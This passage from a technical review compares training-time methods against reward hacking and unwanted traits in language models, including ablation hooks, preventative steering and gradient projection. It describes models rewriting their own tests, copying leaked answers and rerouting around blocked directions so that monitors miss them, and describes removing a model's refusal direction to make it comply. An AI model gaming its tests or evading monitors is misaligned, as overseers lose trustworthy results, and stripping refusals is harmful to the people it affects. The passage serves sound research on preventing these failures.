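Nadaf's experiment comes closer to that case, because its hooks seem to have blocked the training task as well. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. From the differences in activations, Nadaf derived up to four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, with hooks removing those directions at every training step, and evaluated it without the hooks.

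| Model | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Still gives the bad advice it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without hooks | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona directions removed during training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed during training | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The loss pushed the model directly towards reckless advice, but the finished model didn't give it. This is the most encouraging result of its kind for blocking a rewarded hack. Removing the same directions only after ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective, lowering misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%.

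Nadaf measured all of the hooked model's rates with the hooks off, so the model may have learned to give reckless advice only when the persona component is missing. Nadaf also can't tell whether the hooks removed misalignment in particular or the ability to play any character. The random control is weak because Nadaf drew it only once and random directions carry a much smaller share of the activation. Both columns rely on a judge's alignment ratings, so a general shift towards cautious answers would lower both.

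### When the model writes its own examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are fixed, and the hook changes only what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so the hook also changes those answers. If hacks depend on d, the hook makes them rarer, so training reinforces them less often, or not at all if they never appear.

Making attempts rarer may not be enough, though. If a hook made Qwen3-4B's early attempts ten times rarer, four or five would still occur in a run of 200 steps.

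In each training step, the model first generates a batch of answers, and then the training program calculates how likely the model was to produce each one and updates the weights. Many training systems use separate software for these two phases, so a researcher can easily add the hook to only one of them and leave the direction in place in the other.

| Hook active during | Hacks that depend on d | What an update on a successful hack can do |
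|---|---|---|
| Generation and update | become rarer | the gradient through the hook has no component along d |
| Generation only | become rarer | it can strengthen the writing and reading of d |
| Update only | appear as often as usual | the gradient through the hook has no component along d, but the hooked model didn't write the answer |

When the hook is on only during generation, one model writes the answers and a slightly different one learns from them. Let q(y) be the probability of an answer y with the hook on and p(y) its probability with the hook off. The update is meant for answers sampled from p, so the standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by p(y)/q(y). Suppose a hack has a probability of 5% with the hook off and 1% with it on. The corrected update gives it five times the weight each time it appears. Leaving aside the effect on the advantages, the corrected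 update is on average the same as in training without the hook, but noisier.

Training programs usually limit these weights, or compute both probabilities without the hook so that the ratio starts at 1. Hacks then stay rare in the data. But when one occurs, the earlier layers receive the full gradient g, and the update can strengthen the route the hook was meant to block. The hacks most likely to occur are those that depend least on d, so training reinforces them more than hacks that rely on d.

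### Wu and Tang's generation-time suppression

Wu and Tang tested a hook of this kind in reinforcement learning, on the task where the model can rewrite its own tests. They call the method generation-time suppression. At layers in the second half of the network, the hook removes any positive component along the shortcut direction and leaves negative components unchanged.

The final hack rate fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and Tang also measured coding skill on LeetCode problems where the model couldn't access the tests. The share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 6.1% in Phi-4-mini and from 1.9% to 3.0% in Llama. Models trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%, so the hook recovered less than half of the lost skill.

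Wu and Tang attribute the high remaining hack rate to the method acting "only at inference time", which leaves the parameters "free to route around the blocked direction". This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have extracted the shortcut direction again from the suppressed models, or checked whether the remaining hacks still had a high component along the original direction just before the hook. They compared directions before and after training only in models trained without suppression.

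The result is also hard to interpret because Wu and Tang say only that the hook was on "during rollout generation", not whether it was also on during the updates or the final evaluation. Their phrase "only at inference time" suggests that the updates ran without it. In that case, every successful hack could reinforce the models' original use of the shortcut direction. If the hook was also off during the evaluation, the models may have hacked using that direction, without learning a way around it.

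Phi-4-mini hacked 72.3% of the time in the evaluation. If the hook was on, it did so with the positive component removed, so either the model learned a substitute for the shortcut direction during training or much of the hacking never depended on that direction. The second explanation is still possible because Wu and Tang had not ablated the direction in a finished model.

Evaluating each model with the hook on and again with it off would have settled much of this. If a model hacks only with the hook off, its old route to hacking is intact. If it hacks as much with the hook on, it has another route. If it hacks in neither case and can still solve problems, the block has lasted.

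It is also unclear how much of the 25 to 28 point reduction comes from suppressing the shortcut direction in particular. Wu and Tang didn't suppress a placebo direction for comparison, and they report one figure per model without an uncertainty interval. The hook may also have only delayed the hacking, in which case the hacking rate could still have been rising when training stopped at step 200.

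### Training refusal to work without its direction

Researchers can also remove a direction during training to preserve a behaviour rather than prevent it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the direction for refusal so that the model's refusals would stop depending on it.

The behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which in many chat models depends heavily on one direction, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Anyone with the weights can remove this direction, and the model then often complies. Yu and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, shift its activations in much the same way as removing the direction does.

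They therefore fine-tuned three models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction about half of the time, in the last three quarters of the layers. They recomputed the direction every four steps because it can move as the weights change. They did not remove it on harmless requests. After training, they attacked the models by ablating the refusal direction and counted how often harmful requests succeeded.

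| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with the hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples, so the improvement in the last column comes from the hook. Models trained with the hook had learned to refuse without the direction they previously needed for refusal. Their general ability hardly declined. Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.2.

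Yu and colleagues didn't identify what had replaced the direction. In Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts are not centred near zero along the refusal direction, and zeroing the component made the model noticeably worse in early experiments. For the attack, Yu and colleagues instead set the component to its average on harmless prompts. Adding a constant to h′ doesn't change the gradient through the hook, so the derivation above applies to this version too.

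### What this predicts when the reward favours hacking

Refusal feature adversarial training trains a model to refuse while a hook removes the direction that refusal uses. Blocking a hacking direction in an environment with an open loophole is the same procedure, except that training rewards an unwanted behaviour. The model will probably learn to hack without the direction. That could be worse than doing nothing, because a monitor that tracks the direction might miss the new version of the hack. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which used a penalty instead of a hook, found signs of this kind of rerouting for emergent misalignment.

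The comparison with reward hacking is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the block. Yu and colleagues supplied a written refusal for every harmful request, so training pushed the model to refuse from the first step. In reinforcement learning, the model must first produce a successful hack before training can reward it, so a hook that prevents every hack also removes the pressure to hack. Yu and colleagues' models had also learned to refuse long before the hook was added, and probably had other partial routes to refusal that training could strengthen. A model that has hardly ever hacked may have fewer such routes to hacking.

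A model can also earn the reward without hacking, since a correct solution earns as much as a hack. In refusal training, by contrast, only a refusal satisfies the loss. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking when they trained it on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still went back to it. A hook should therefore be most likely to work when the model can often earn the reward honestly, because the hook then has to suppress hacking only until honest solutions become dominant.

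Drake and Eberstadt propose a similar condition for emergent misalignment. They argue that removing a persona direction works when the persona is only a shortcut to the training task, as with insecure code, and backfires when the training data express the persona openly, as with harmful medical advice. A rewarded hack looks more like the second case. But their evidence that removal backfires comes from subtracting the direction during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, while subtracting random directions left them at or below the usual rate. In the 32B model, misaligned answers rose less, from 19% to 28%.

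If the hook subtracts a fixed amount, h′ = h − βd, the gradient that reaches h is g, whereas with ablation it is Pg. Under subtraction, the earlier layers can learn to add βd to offset the hook, and this addition remains when the hook is removed. Ablation removes the component along d whatever its size, so the earlier layers can't offset it by making that component larger.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers while subtracting a sycophancy direction from the activations. When the subtraction was moderately strong, the finished models were more sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, as one would expect from such compensation.

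## Adding the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it

If subtracting a sycophancy direction during training leaves a model more sycophantic, adding the direction might leave it less so. Chen and colleagues proposed this in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, describe the method, preventative steering, as adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it at evaluation. The hook computes

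h′ = h + βd

Adding the sycophancy direction to a finished model makes its answers more sycophantic. But adding it during training on sycophantic examples makes the weights shift less toward sycophancy, because the added direction already produces part of the sycophancy in the examples.

### A toy case

Suppose a single trait score measures how far a model sides with its user, and the training examples call for a score of 1. During training, the score is the sum of the weights' contribution and the hook's contribution, and the weights change until that sum is 1.

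| Hook during training | Weights at the start | What the weights learn | Score without the hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adds 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subtracts 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ablates d, hiding 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 in other directions | 1.3 |

In the last row, the model starts with 0.3 along d, which the hook removes during training. The loss is computed from a score of 0, so the model learns the full 1.0 in directions that the hook doesn't affect. Because the original 0.3 doesn't affect the loss, training leaves it in place, and the score rises to 1.3 when the hook is removed. Without a hook, the model would have learned 0.7 and stopped at 1.0, so here ablation does more harm than doing nothing.

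All of this assumes that the model fits its target fully. With ablation, the assumption fails if training finds no other route to the target. Nadaf's model, for instance, never learned to give the reckless advice in its training data. It also fails if training ends early or if something holds the weights near their starting point. Wang, Zou and Wu describe this second case with a formula for what the weights contribute after training:

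a = (w(t − β) + ρa₀) / (w + ρ)

Here t is the score needed to fit the examples, a₀ is the weights' initial contribution, w is the strength of the pull towards t, and ρ is the resistance to change. With no resistance, this reduces to the toy case. With a₀ = 0, t = 1, w = 3 and ρ = 1, the weights' contribution ends at 0.75 after ordinary training, 0.3 after training with 0.6 added, and 1.2 after training with 0.6 subtracted. The effect has the same sign as in the toy case, but its size falls from 0.6 to 0.45.

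The toy case also predicts that adding more of the direction than the examples require should push the weights below zero. If the examples don't require the trait at all, adding any positive amount should do this.

### Three models trained to be sycophantic

Wang and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting a direction on three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). For each model, they collected requests in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgement, such as requests to endorse a bad plan. The model answered each request twice, once when told to please the user and once when told to judge independently. From 1,400 such pairs of answers, they chose the SAE latent whose strength differed most between the two kinds of answer, and used its direction.

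They first checked the direction in the models before fine-tuning. In the 2B model, adding it turned 87.7% of the initially independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting the same amount turned 57.4% of the initially sycophantic answers independent.

They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, with the hook active wherever the model predicted part of an answer. After removing the hook, they tested each model on 400 other requests, and a different language model judged the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B-A3B model gave 345 sycophantic answers. Adding the direction at a dose of 5 cut this by 62.0%, to 131. The same dose lowered sycophancy in the 2B model by 43 percentage points. Subtracting a modest amount of the direction raised sycophancy in all three models.

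Wang and colleagues used the directions of three random SAE latents in each model as placebos. They measured the difference between the two signs as the sycophancy rate after subtraction minus the rate after addition, averaged over doses of 1, 2 and 5.

| Model | Sycophancy direction | Three random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.8 points | 1.2, 0.5, −5.8 |
| 9B | 6.5 points | 0.8, −1.1, 0.2 |
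| 35B-A3B | 41.0 points | 15.0, −6.0, −14.5 |

At these doses, the effect depends on which direction the hook adds. But at stronger doses in the 35B-A3B model, random directions reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen one. A low sycophancy rate at a high dose is therefore poor evidence that the weights have compensated for the chosen direction. Very strong doses also made the models' answers repetitive or unclear, and the judge doesn't count such answers as sycophantic. Wang and colleagues used one training seed, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between runs.

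The hook was also active on the ordinary instruction examples, which presumably called for little sycophancy. Based on the toy case, training on those examples would make the weights write less of the direction than before. Some of the reduction may come from this rather than from the weights having to contribute less to the sycophantic answers. A run with the hook active only on the sycophantic examples would help separate the two effects.

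### Where the toy case holds and where it breaks

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied how the hook affects the training signal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice while adding a persona vector for "evil" at one layer. A judge then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

Before training, the cosine similarity between the evil persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would push the activations was 0.0122, so the examples pushed the model towards evil. Adding the vector at strength 2 changed the similarity to −0.0214, so the same examples pushed the model away from evil. Adding a random vector of the same length didn't reverse the push towards evil, and the model still learned 98% as much evil as it would have with no vector added.

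The weights compensated for the evil vector added during training. Once the vector was removed, the component of the model's activations along it was 7.0 lower than in the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that component by 5.7.

But the model learns more from the examples than one number can describe. The loss on the evil examples was lowest at a strength of about 0.75. Above that, the hook supplied more of the direction than the model needed to fit the examples, so in the toy case the weights would have no evil left to learn. Yet the finished model scored 63.3 after training at strength 1, compared with 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. The score fell to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. The model apparently learns evil partly through other directions, and offsetting those as well takes a high strength.

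In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, without changing the activations. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model's evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. So removing the direct pressure along a direction wasn't enough to stop the model from learning the trait. This doesn't show that directional ablation fails, because ablation also changes the activations. When they instead forced the component to push away from evil, the score fell to 0.5, but continuing this beyond one epoch made the model incoherent.

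The prediction that the trait could fall below its starting level held up better. Grant and colleagues first made a model moderately evil, with a score of 34.3. After further training on similar data with the steering hook, its score fell to 2.1. Preventative steering can therefore reduce a trait that a model already has, whereas ablation mostly leaves it in place.

Adding a trait's vector during training gave a similar result when the data didn't teach the trait. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary medical answers while adding a sycophancy or hallucination vector. The score for each trait fell from its starting level to about zero.

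Adding the direction too strongly can also stop the model from learning harmless things. When Grant and colleagues put all the evil examples in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. Adding the direction at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and the strengths that blocked evil almost completely also blocked the capitals. A developer would want the model to keep harmless lessons like this, just as they would want a coding model to keep learning to code.

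Chen and Arditi taught a model 1,000 recent facts and found that preventative steering preserved more accuracy than subtracting the hallucination direction after training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to make things up. When they used enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the direction from the finished model reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 37%.

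The results for hallucination are sometimes weaker. When the training data directly taught Qwen2.5-7B to hallucinate, Grant and colleagues lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, and in Qwen3-4B they barely changed it. The training examples already pushed Qwen3-4B away from the hallucination vector before the hook was added, so the vector was probably a poor description of what they taught.

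Tang and colleagues also found only partial protection against sycophancy in three instruction-tuned models. Training on sycophantic data raised sycophancy to between 89% and 100%. At their highest steering strength, it was 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Each figure comes from one run. They chose the layer for the 14B model by scaling up from the 7B one, so a different layer might have worked better.

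### Less sycophancy did not reliably mean more refusal

A model that is less eager to please might also refuse more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested this on 296 clearly harmful requests, with the hook removed. In the 35B-A3B model, the dose that cut sycophancy by 62.0% raised refusals only from 237 to 242. In the 2B model, the same dose lowered the refusal rate by 7.1 percentage points. Random directions could raise refusals as much as the chosen direction, or more.

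They then added a sentence or two of user pressure to each request, such as an appeal to trust or a warning that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. The doses in this test were stronger, at 10 in the 2B model, 80 in the 9B and 30 in the 35B-A3B.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary sycophancy training | Training with the direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
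| 35B-A3B | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

The 35B-A3B model recovered about 95% of the refusals it had lost through ordinary sycophancy training, and the 9B model recovered more than half. This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy than it seems. Wang and colleagues compared these models with ordinary fine-tuning and the base models, but not with models given a random direction at the same dose. At the stronger doses, random directions had also begun to lower sycophancy.

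The 2B base model refused only 41.9% of the plain requests, so pressure to comply made it refuse more often. After training at a dose of 10, it also refused 75.7% of the plain requests, although a dose of 5 had reduced refusal. Something other than sycophancy is evidently affecting these rates.

Tang and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between the effects on a trait and on refusal. After training on hallucinated answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark. Adding the hallucination vector during training cut this to 4.4%, though the model still hallucinated 77.3% of the time. With the sycophancy vector, the changes in refusal were smaller and differed between benchmarks. In the 14B model, compliance on HarmBench stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Adding a direction can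 evidently change behaviours other than the one it is named after.

### Whether the logic carries over to reinforcement learning

All these experiments use supervised fine-tuning. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give an argument for extending the method to rewards. Many training methods maximise a reward while penalising departures from the starting model π₀. The best policy then has the form

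π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward r partly favours sycophancy, the exponential makes sycophantic answers more likely by some factor. A hook that already makes them more likely by that factor leaves the weights nothing to add.

This is the toy case again, with the reward and the penalty together setting the target, so the argument depends on how the penalty works. If the training program also runs the starting model with the hook, the target moves by as much as the hook adds, and the weights have as much to learn as they would without the hook. Without a penalty, there is no finite target, and training keeps pushing the model toward whatever earns the most reward.

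Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They altered 5% of the training data to teach Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence, and steering substantially reduced these traits. When trained on unaltered data, the model became sycophantic about physics, and even their best method didn't reduce this by a statistically significant amount.

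They also tried to strengthen refusal by steering against what the preferred answers taught, but the refusal direction had less influence on the model afterwards than before. They suggest that the model may have learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards the unwanted behaviour on the rejected answers worked better.

This kind of preference training still uses fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and adding a hacking direction makes it try more hacks. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviors the reward function scores. With a hacking direction added, Qwen3-4B might find the overwrite-tests hack in the first batch instead of after several training steps.

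Suppose that, while the hook is on, the model hacks with probability p and otherwise fails, and that only hacks earn the reward. The learning push, meaning the average pressure on the model's log-odds of hacking, is then 1 − p in supervised training on examples of hacks and √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO with large groups of answers.

| Probability of a hack with the hook on | Push in supervised training | Push in GRPO |
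|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In supervised training, adding the direction always weakens the push towards the unwanted behaviour. In GRPO, if adding it raises the probability of hacking from 1% to 50%, the push becomes five times stronger. The push weakens only if hacking becomes so common that few non-hacking answers are left for comparison. But the model then also learns little about solving the problems, and the small remaining push is still towards more hacking. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding a strong dose of the direction reversed the push.

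It is worse to add the direction only while the model writes its answers. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) does this deliberately to teach a model a *desired* behaviour. For each problem, the model writes answers under several steering strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3. The reward combines correctness with a bonus that increases with the steering strength, and the update is applied to the model without steering. The finished model then shows more of the behaviour on its own. If the added direction were one for hacking, the model would learn to hack even without the bonus, because the steered answers would contain more hacks and the hacks would earn the reward.

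There is still an argument for adding a direction rather than ablating it. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* holds that blocking high-reward actions creates pressure to find a way around the block, while shaping the motives behind those actions need not. Adding a direction leaves the reward available, so there is less pressure on the model to find another way to get it. This helps only if the model learns to associate the hacking with the added direction and stops hacking when the direction is removed.

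Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour during training, instead of adding a vector. Results suggest that this can reduce the behaviour once the prompt is removed, but they vary. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found almost no hacking after the prompt's removal, while *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found only partial and inconsistent suppression. Preventative steering, which does add a vector, failed to stop reward hacking in a direct reinforcement learning test.

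## Projecting the weight updates

Gradient projection edits the weight updates directly instead of changing the model's activations, as hooks do. Hooks affect the weights only through what the altered model learns. Projection can either remove an unwanted part of each update or keep only a trusted part.

For a weight matrix W, the gradient G is a matrix of the same shape, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes with one weight. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of G from W. Let u be a unit vector in the space of W's outputs. Deleting u from the gradient gives

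G′ = G − uuᵀG

To keep a trusted part instead, researchers put K output directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, into the columns of a matrix U and compute

G′ = UUᵀG

If W has 2,000 outputs, training can still update W in 1,999 directions after one is deleted, but in only ten if the researchers keep just ten. Deletion therefore works only if the researchers have found every direction the hack could use. Keeping only trusted directions requires no knowledge of the hack, but those directions must allow the model to learn the task without allowing it to learn the hack.

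### Why activation directions and update directions differ

When W receives an input x and the loss has gradient δ at W's output, the gradient for W is G = δxᵀ. Removing u from G gives (δ − (u·δ)u)xᵀ. An ablation hook placed just after W changes the gradient in the same way.

Unlike the hook, gradient projection leaves the existing component along u in the activations, and the matrices that read u can learn to respond to it more strongly. Preventing this requires a second projection, G − Guuᵀ, on the input side of each of these matrices. Even then, the component along u can drift, as it can with a hook.

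Some researchers instead define update directions in the space of all of W's entries. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, such a direction has 4 million entries. One output direction u corresponds to a 2,000-dimensional subspace of this space, because W can learn to write u in response to any of 2,000 independent inputs. More generally, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that if the gradients at the output of a d × d matrix lie in r directions, the weight gradients span at most r·d dimensions.

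Conversely, the average gradient from a set of hacks is one direction in the larger space, but it may change W's output along hundreds of directions. Finding a hacking direction in the activations doesn't identify the updates that teach hacking. This may be partly why removing the gradient's component along the "evil" persona vector achieved so little in Grant and colleagues' experiment.

### Deleting a refusal subspace

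A clearer case of deletion comes from work on over-refusal, where a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They computed the ten directions in weight space that account for most of the size of the harmful examples' gradients. They then deleted those directions from the gradients of the harmless examples that sound dangerous, and left all other gradients unchanged.

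They measured the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer, on held-out requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. In Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this difference from 0.187 to −0.086, and fine-tuning with the projection lowered it to −0.141. Most of the drop therefore came from training on helpful answers, and the projection contributed about a sixth of it in Gemma-7B and roughly a tenth in two Llama-2 models.

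One of the controls run by Chen, Hao and colleagues suggests a problem with computing a "hacking subspace" in this way. In Llama-2-7B, the top ten directions accounted for 78% of the squared size of the gradients when harmful requests were paired with refusals, 57% when harmless requests were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when harmless requests were paired with helpful answers. Much of the concentration evidently arises because refusals resemble one another as text. Hacks also share text. For example, every answer that overwrites run_tests() contains that function's name, so deleting what the gradients of such answers share might mostly make it harder for the model to write the name.

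### Trusted-direction gradient alignment

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead keep a trusted part of the update. They build on the finding in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) that improvements in reasoning come mostly from one dominant direction of weight change, which evolves roughly linearly during training. They hypothesize that a model starts to hack when its updates drift off this path.

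They test it with a loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt puts the correct answer in front of a maths problem, where it looks like the problem's number. For example, a problem about a horse that earns carrots on a chessboard begins with "0." A model trained on such prompts worked out an answer of 2 carrots and then answered 0. The true reward is the model's score on prompts without the leaked answer.

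To find the dominant directions, Deng, Huang and colleagues subtract the starting weights from the current ones and apply a singular value decomposition to the difference:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ. Its singular value σᵢ gives its strength, and the strongest term comes first.

In a clean run of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity between u₁ at step 20 and u₁ at step 80 was around 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The top five directions showed the same pattern.

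This is only a correlation, and the direction of the updates can change for reasons other than reward hacking. Ordinary training raised the proxy reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the model was probably switching from solving problems to copying answers between steps 20 and 80. A model switching to a new and legitimate skill might change direction just as sharply. Deng, Huang and colleagues also compared each run with its own earlier state, so the result doesn't show that the hacking run moved away from the particular directions that their method treats as trustworthy.

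The method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), works as follows:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
2. For each weight matrix, decompose the resulting ΔW and keep the top K output directions as the columns of U.
3. Give each direction the weight αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K), and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ.
4. During reinforcement learning with the loophole open, replace every gradient G by UΛUᵀG.

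The projection restricts only the output side. With K = 10, a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix can still learn 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 independent numbers, which determine what it writes along the ten directions for each input.

The comparison also included gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly.

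| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs of ordinary training, the model could no longer solve any problem without the leaked answer. With TDGA it solved slightly more than half. At K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. At K = 5 and K = 10, the runs stayed free of hacking until about step 200.

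### What the TDGA result leaves open

The last column of the table is less reassuring than it looks for K = 5 and K = 10, because the two-epoch measurement seems to fall just before those runs began to hack. The training settings imply 2,048 answers per step, or 256 problems at 8 answers each. One pass through the 24,379 problems takes about 95 steps, which puts the measurement near step 190.

TDGA also did little to raise the best true reward. Ordinary training reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so a developer who could measure the true reward might have stopped there and lost at most 0.036. If the evaluation used all 1,498 held-out problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.013, so most of the differences between the peaks are within noise. TDGA's advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know when to stop.

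It is unclear how much the model learned after the clean warm-up, because Deng, Huang and colleagues don't report its accuracy before training or after the supervised steps. If it already solved about half of the problems by then, a method that only kept the weights from moving would produce the same flat scores and absence of hacking. The K = 1 run, whose true reward stayed between 0.514 and 0.522, fits this explanation and the intended one equally well.

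TDGA makes the updates smaller in two ways. First, it discards everything outside the trusted subspace. Projecting a gradient onto 10 random output directions out of 2,000 would keep 0.5% of its squared length on average, or about 7% of its length. The trusted directions presumably keep more, but the paper doesn't report how much. Second, the weights in Λ shrink what remains. If K = 2 and the singular values are 8 and 2, TDGA multiplies the two remaining components by 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose a gradient has components 3 and 4 along the trusted directions and 12 elsewhere, so its length is 13. Plain projection reduces it to (3, 4), with length 5, while TDGA reduces it to (2.4, 0.8), with length about 2.5.

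Smaller steps could delay hacking whatever their direction. Two controls would test this: projecting the updates onto K random directions, and running ordinary training with the learning rate lowered until its steps match TDGA's in size. The paper reports neither. The second is especially relevant because the paper's learning rate, 10⁻⁵, is ten times the one that Wang, Joshi and colleagues used for their maths runs, which may partly explain why the model hacked so soon under ordinary training.

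The weak results for the other methods may also depend on the settings. Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse in TDGA's comparison, but in *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* it stopped models from gaming a language model that judged their maths answers.

Supervised steps may also be the wrong source of directions for reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in published models. Supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the weights that carry a matrix's largest singular directions, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly avoided them. Reinforcement learning confined to those weights performed worst of the variants tested. The comparison with TDGA is indirect, because the paper takes its directions from the original weights and TDGA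 takes them from the change in the weights. But if the two sets of directions overlap, TDGA may block much of what reinforcement learning would normally do, including the legitimate part.

### How Adam can undo a projection

The formulas so far assume plain gradient descent. Adam takes smaller steps for weights that have recently had large gradients, which can tilt a projected gradient back towards a deleted direction. Suppose the deleted direction is (1, 1) and projection has left the gradient (1, −1). The two are at right angles because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. If the second weight's recent gradients have been twice as large as the first's, Adam turns (1, −1) into (1, −0.5), apart from an overall factor. The dot product with (1, 1) is now 0.5, so the weights move along the deleted direction.

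*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) contains a bound on this leakage. The bound is proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the weights, and it is zero if the scaling is uniform.

Chen, Hao and colleagues measured the leakage in their over-refusal experiment. After Adam rescaled the projected gradients, 3.6% to 4.7% of their length was back in the refusal subspace, 84% to 89% less than without projection. This leakage was small in their models, but if it kept a consistent direction it could add up over a long run. They also trained without weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero and so would also move the weights along protected directions.

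Adam can do much more to distort a method that keeps only trusted directions. With K = 1, every projected gradient has the form u₁wᵀ, so all the gradients in row i of the matrix are proportional to the i-th entry of u₁. Adam divides by their typical size, which leaves only the sign of that entry. For example, an output direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1, 1) at every step. If u₁ is long and its entries follow a normal distribution, the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with u₁.

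Deng, Huang and colleagues don't name their optimiser. If they passed projected gradients to Adam, their K = 1 run confined each matrix's updates to a single output direction, but not the trusted one. Its success would then be evidence that severely restricting training works, and weaker evidence that the clean direction can be trusted. Adam would also cancel much of the overall shrinkage described above, because multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change Adam's step.

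The simplest remedy is to project the step after Adam computes it. Another is to run Adam on the K coordinates UᵀG and multiply the result by U, which keeps the step in the trusted subspace. *LDAdam* (2024), an optimiser that keeps its statistics in a low-dimensional subspace, uses coordinates of this kind.

### How curvature bends training back

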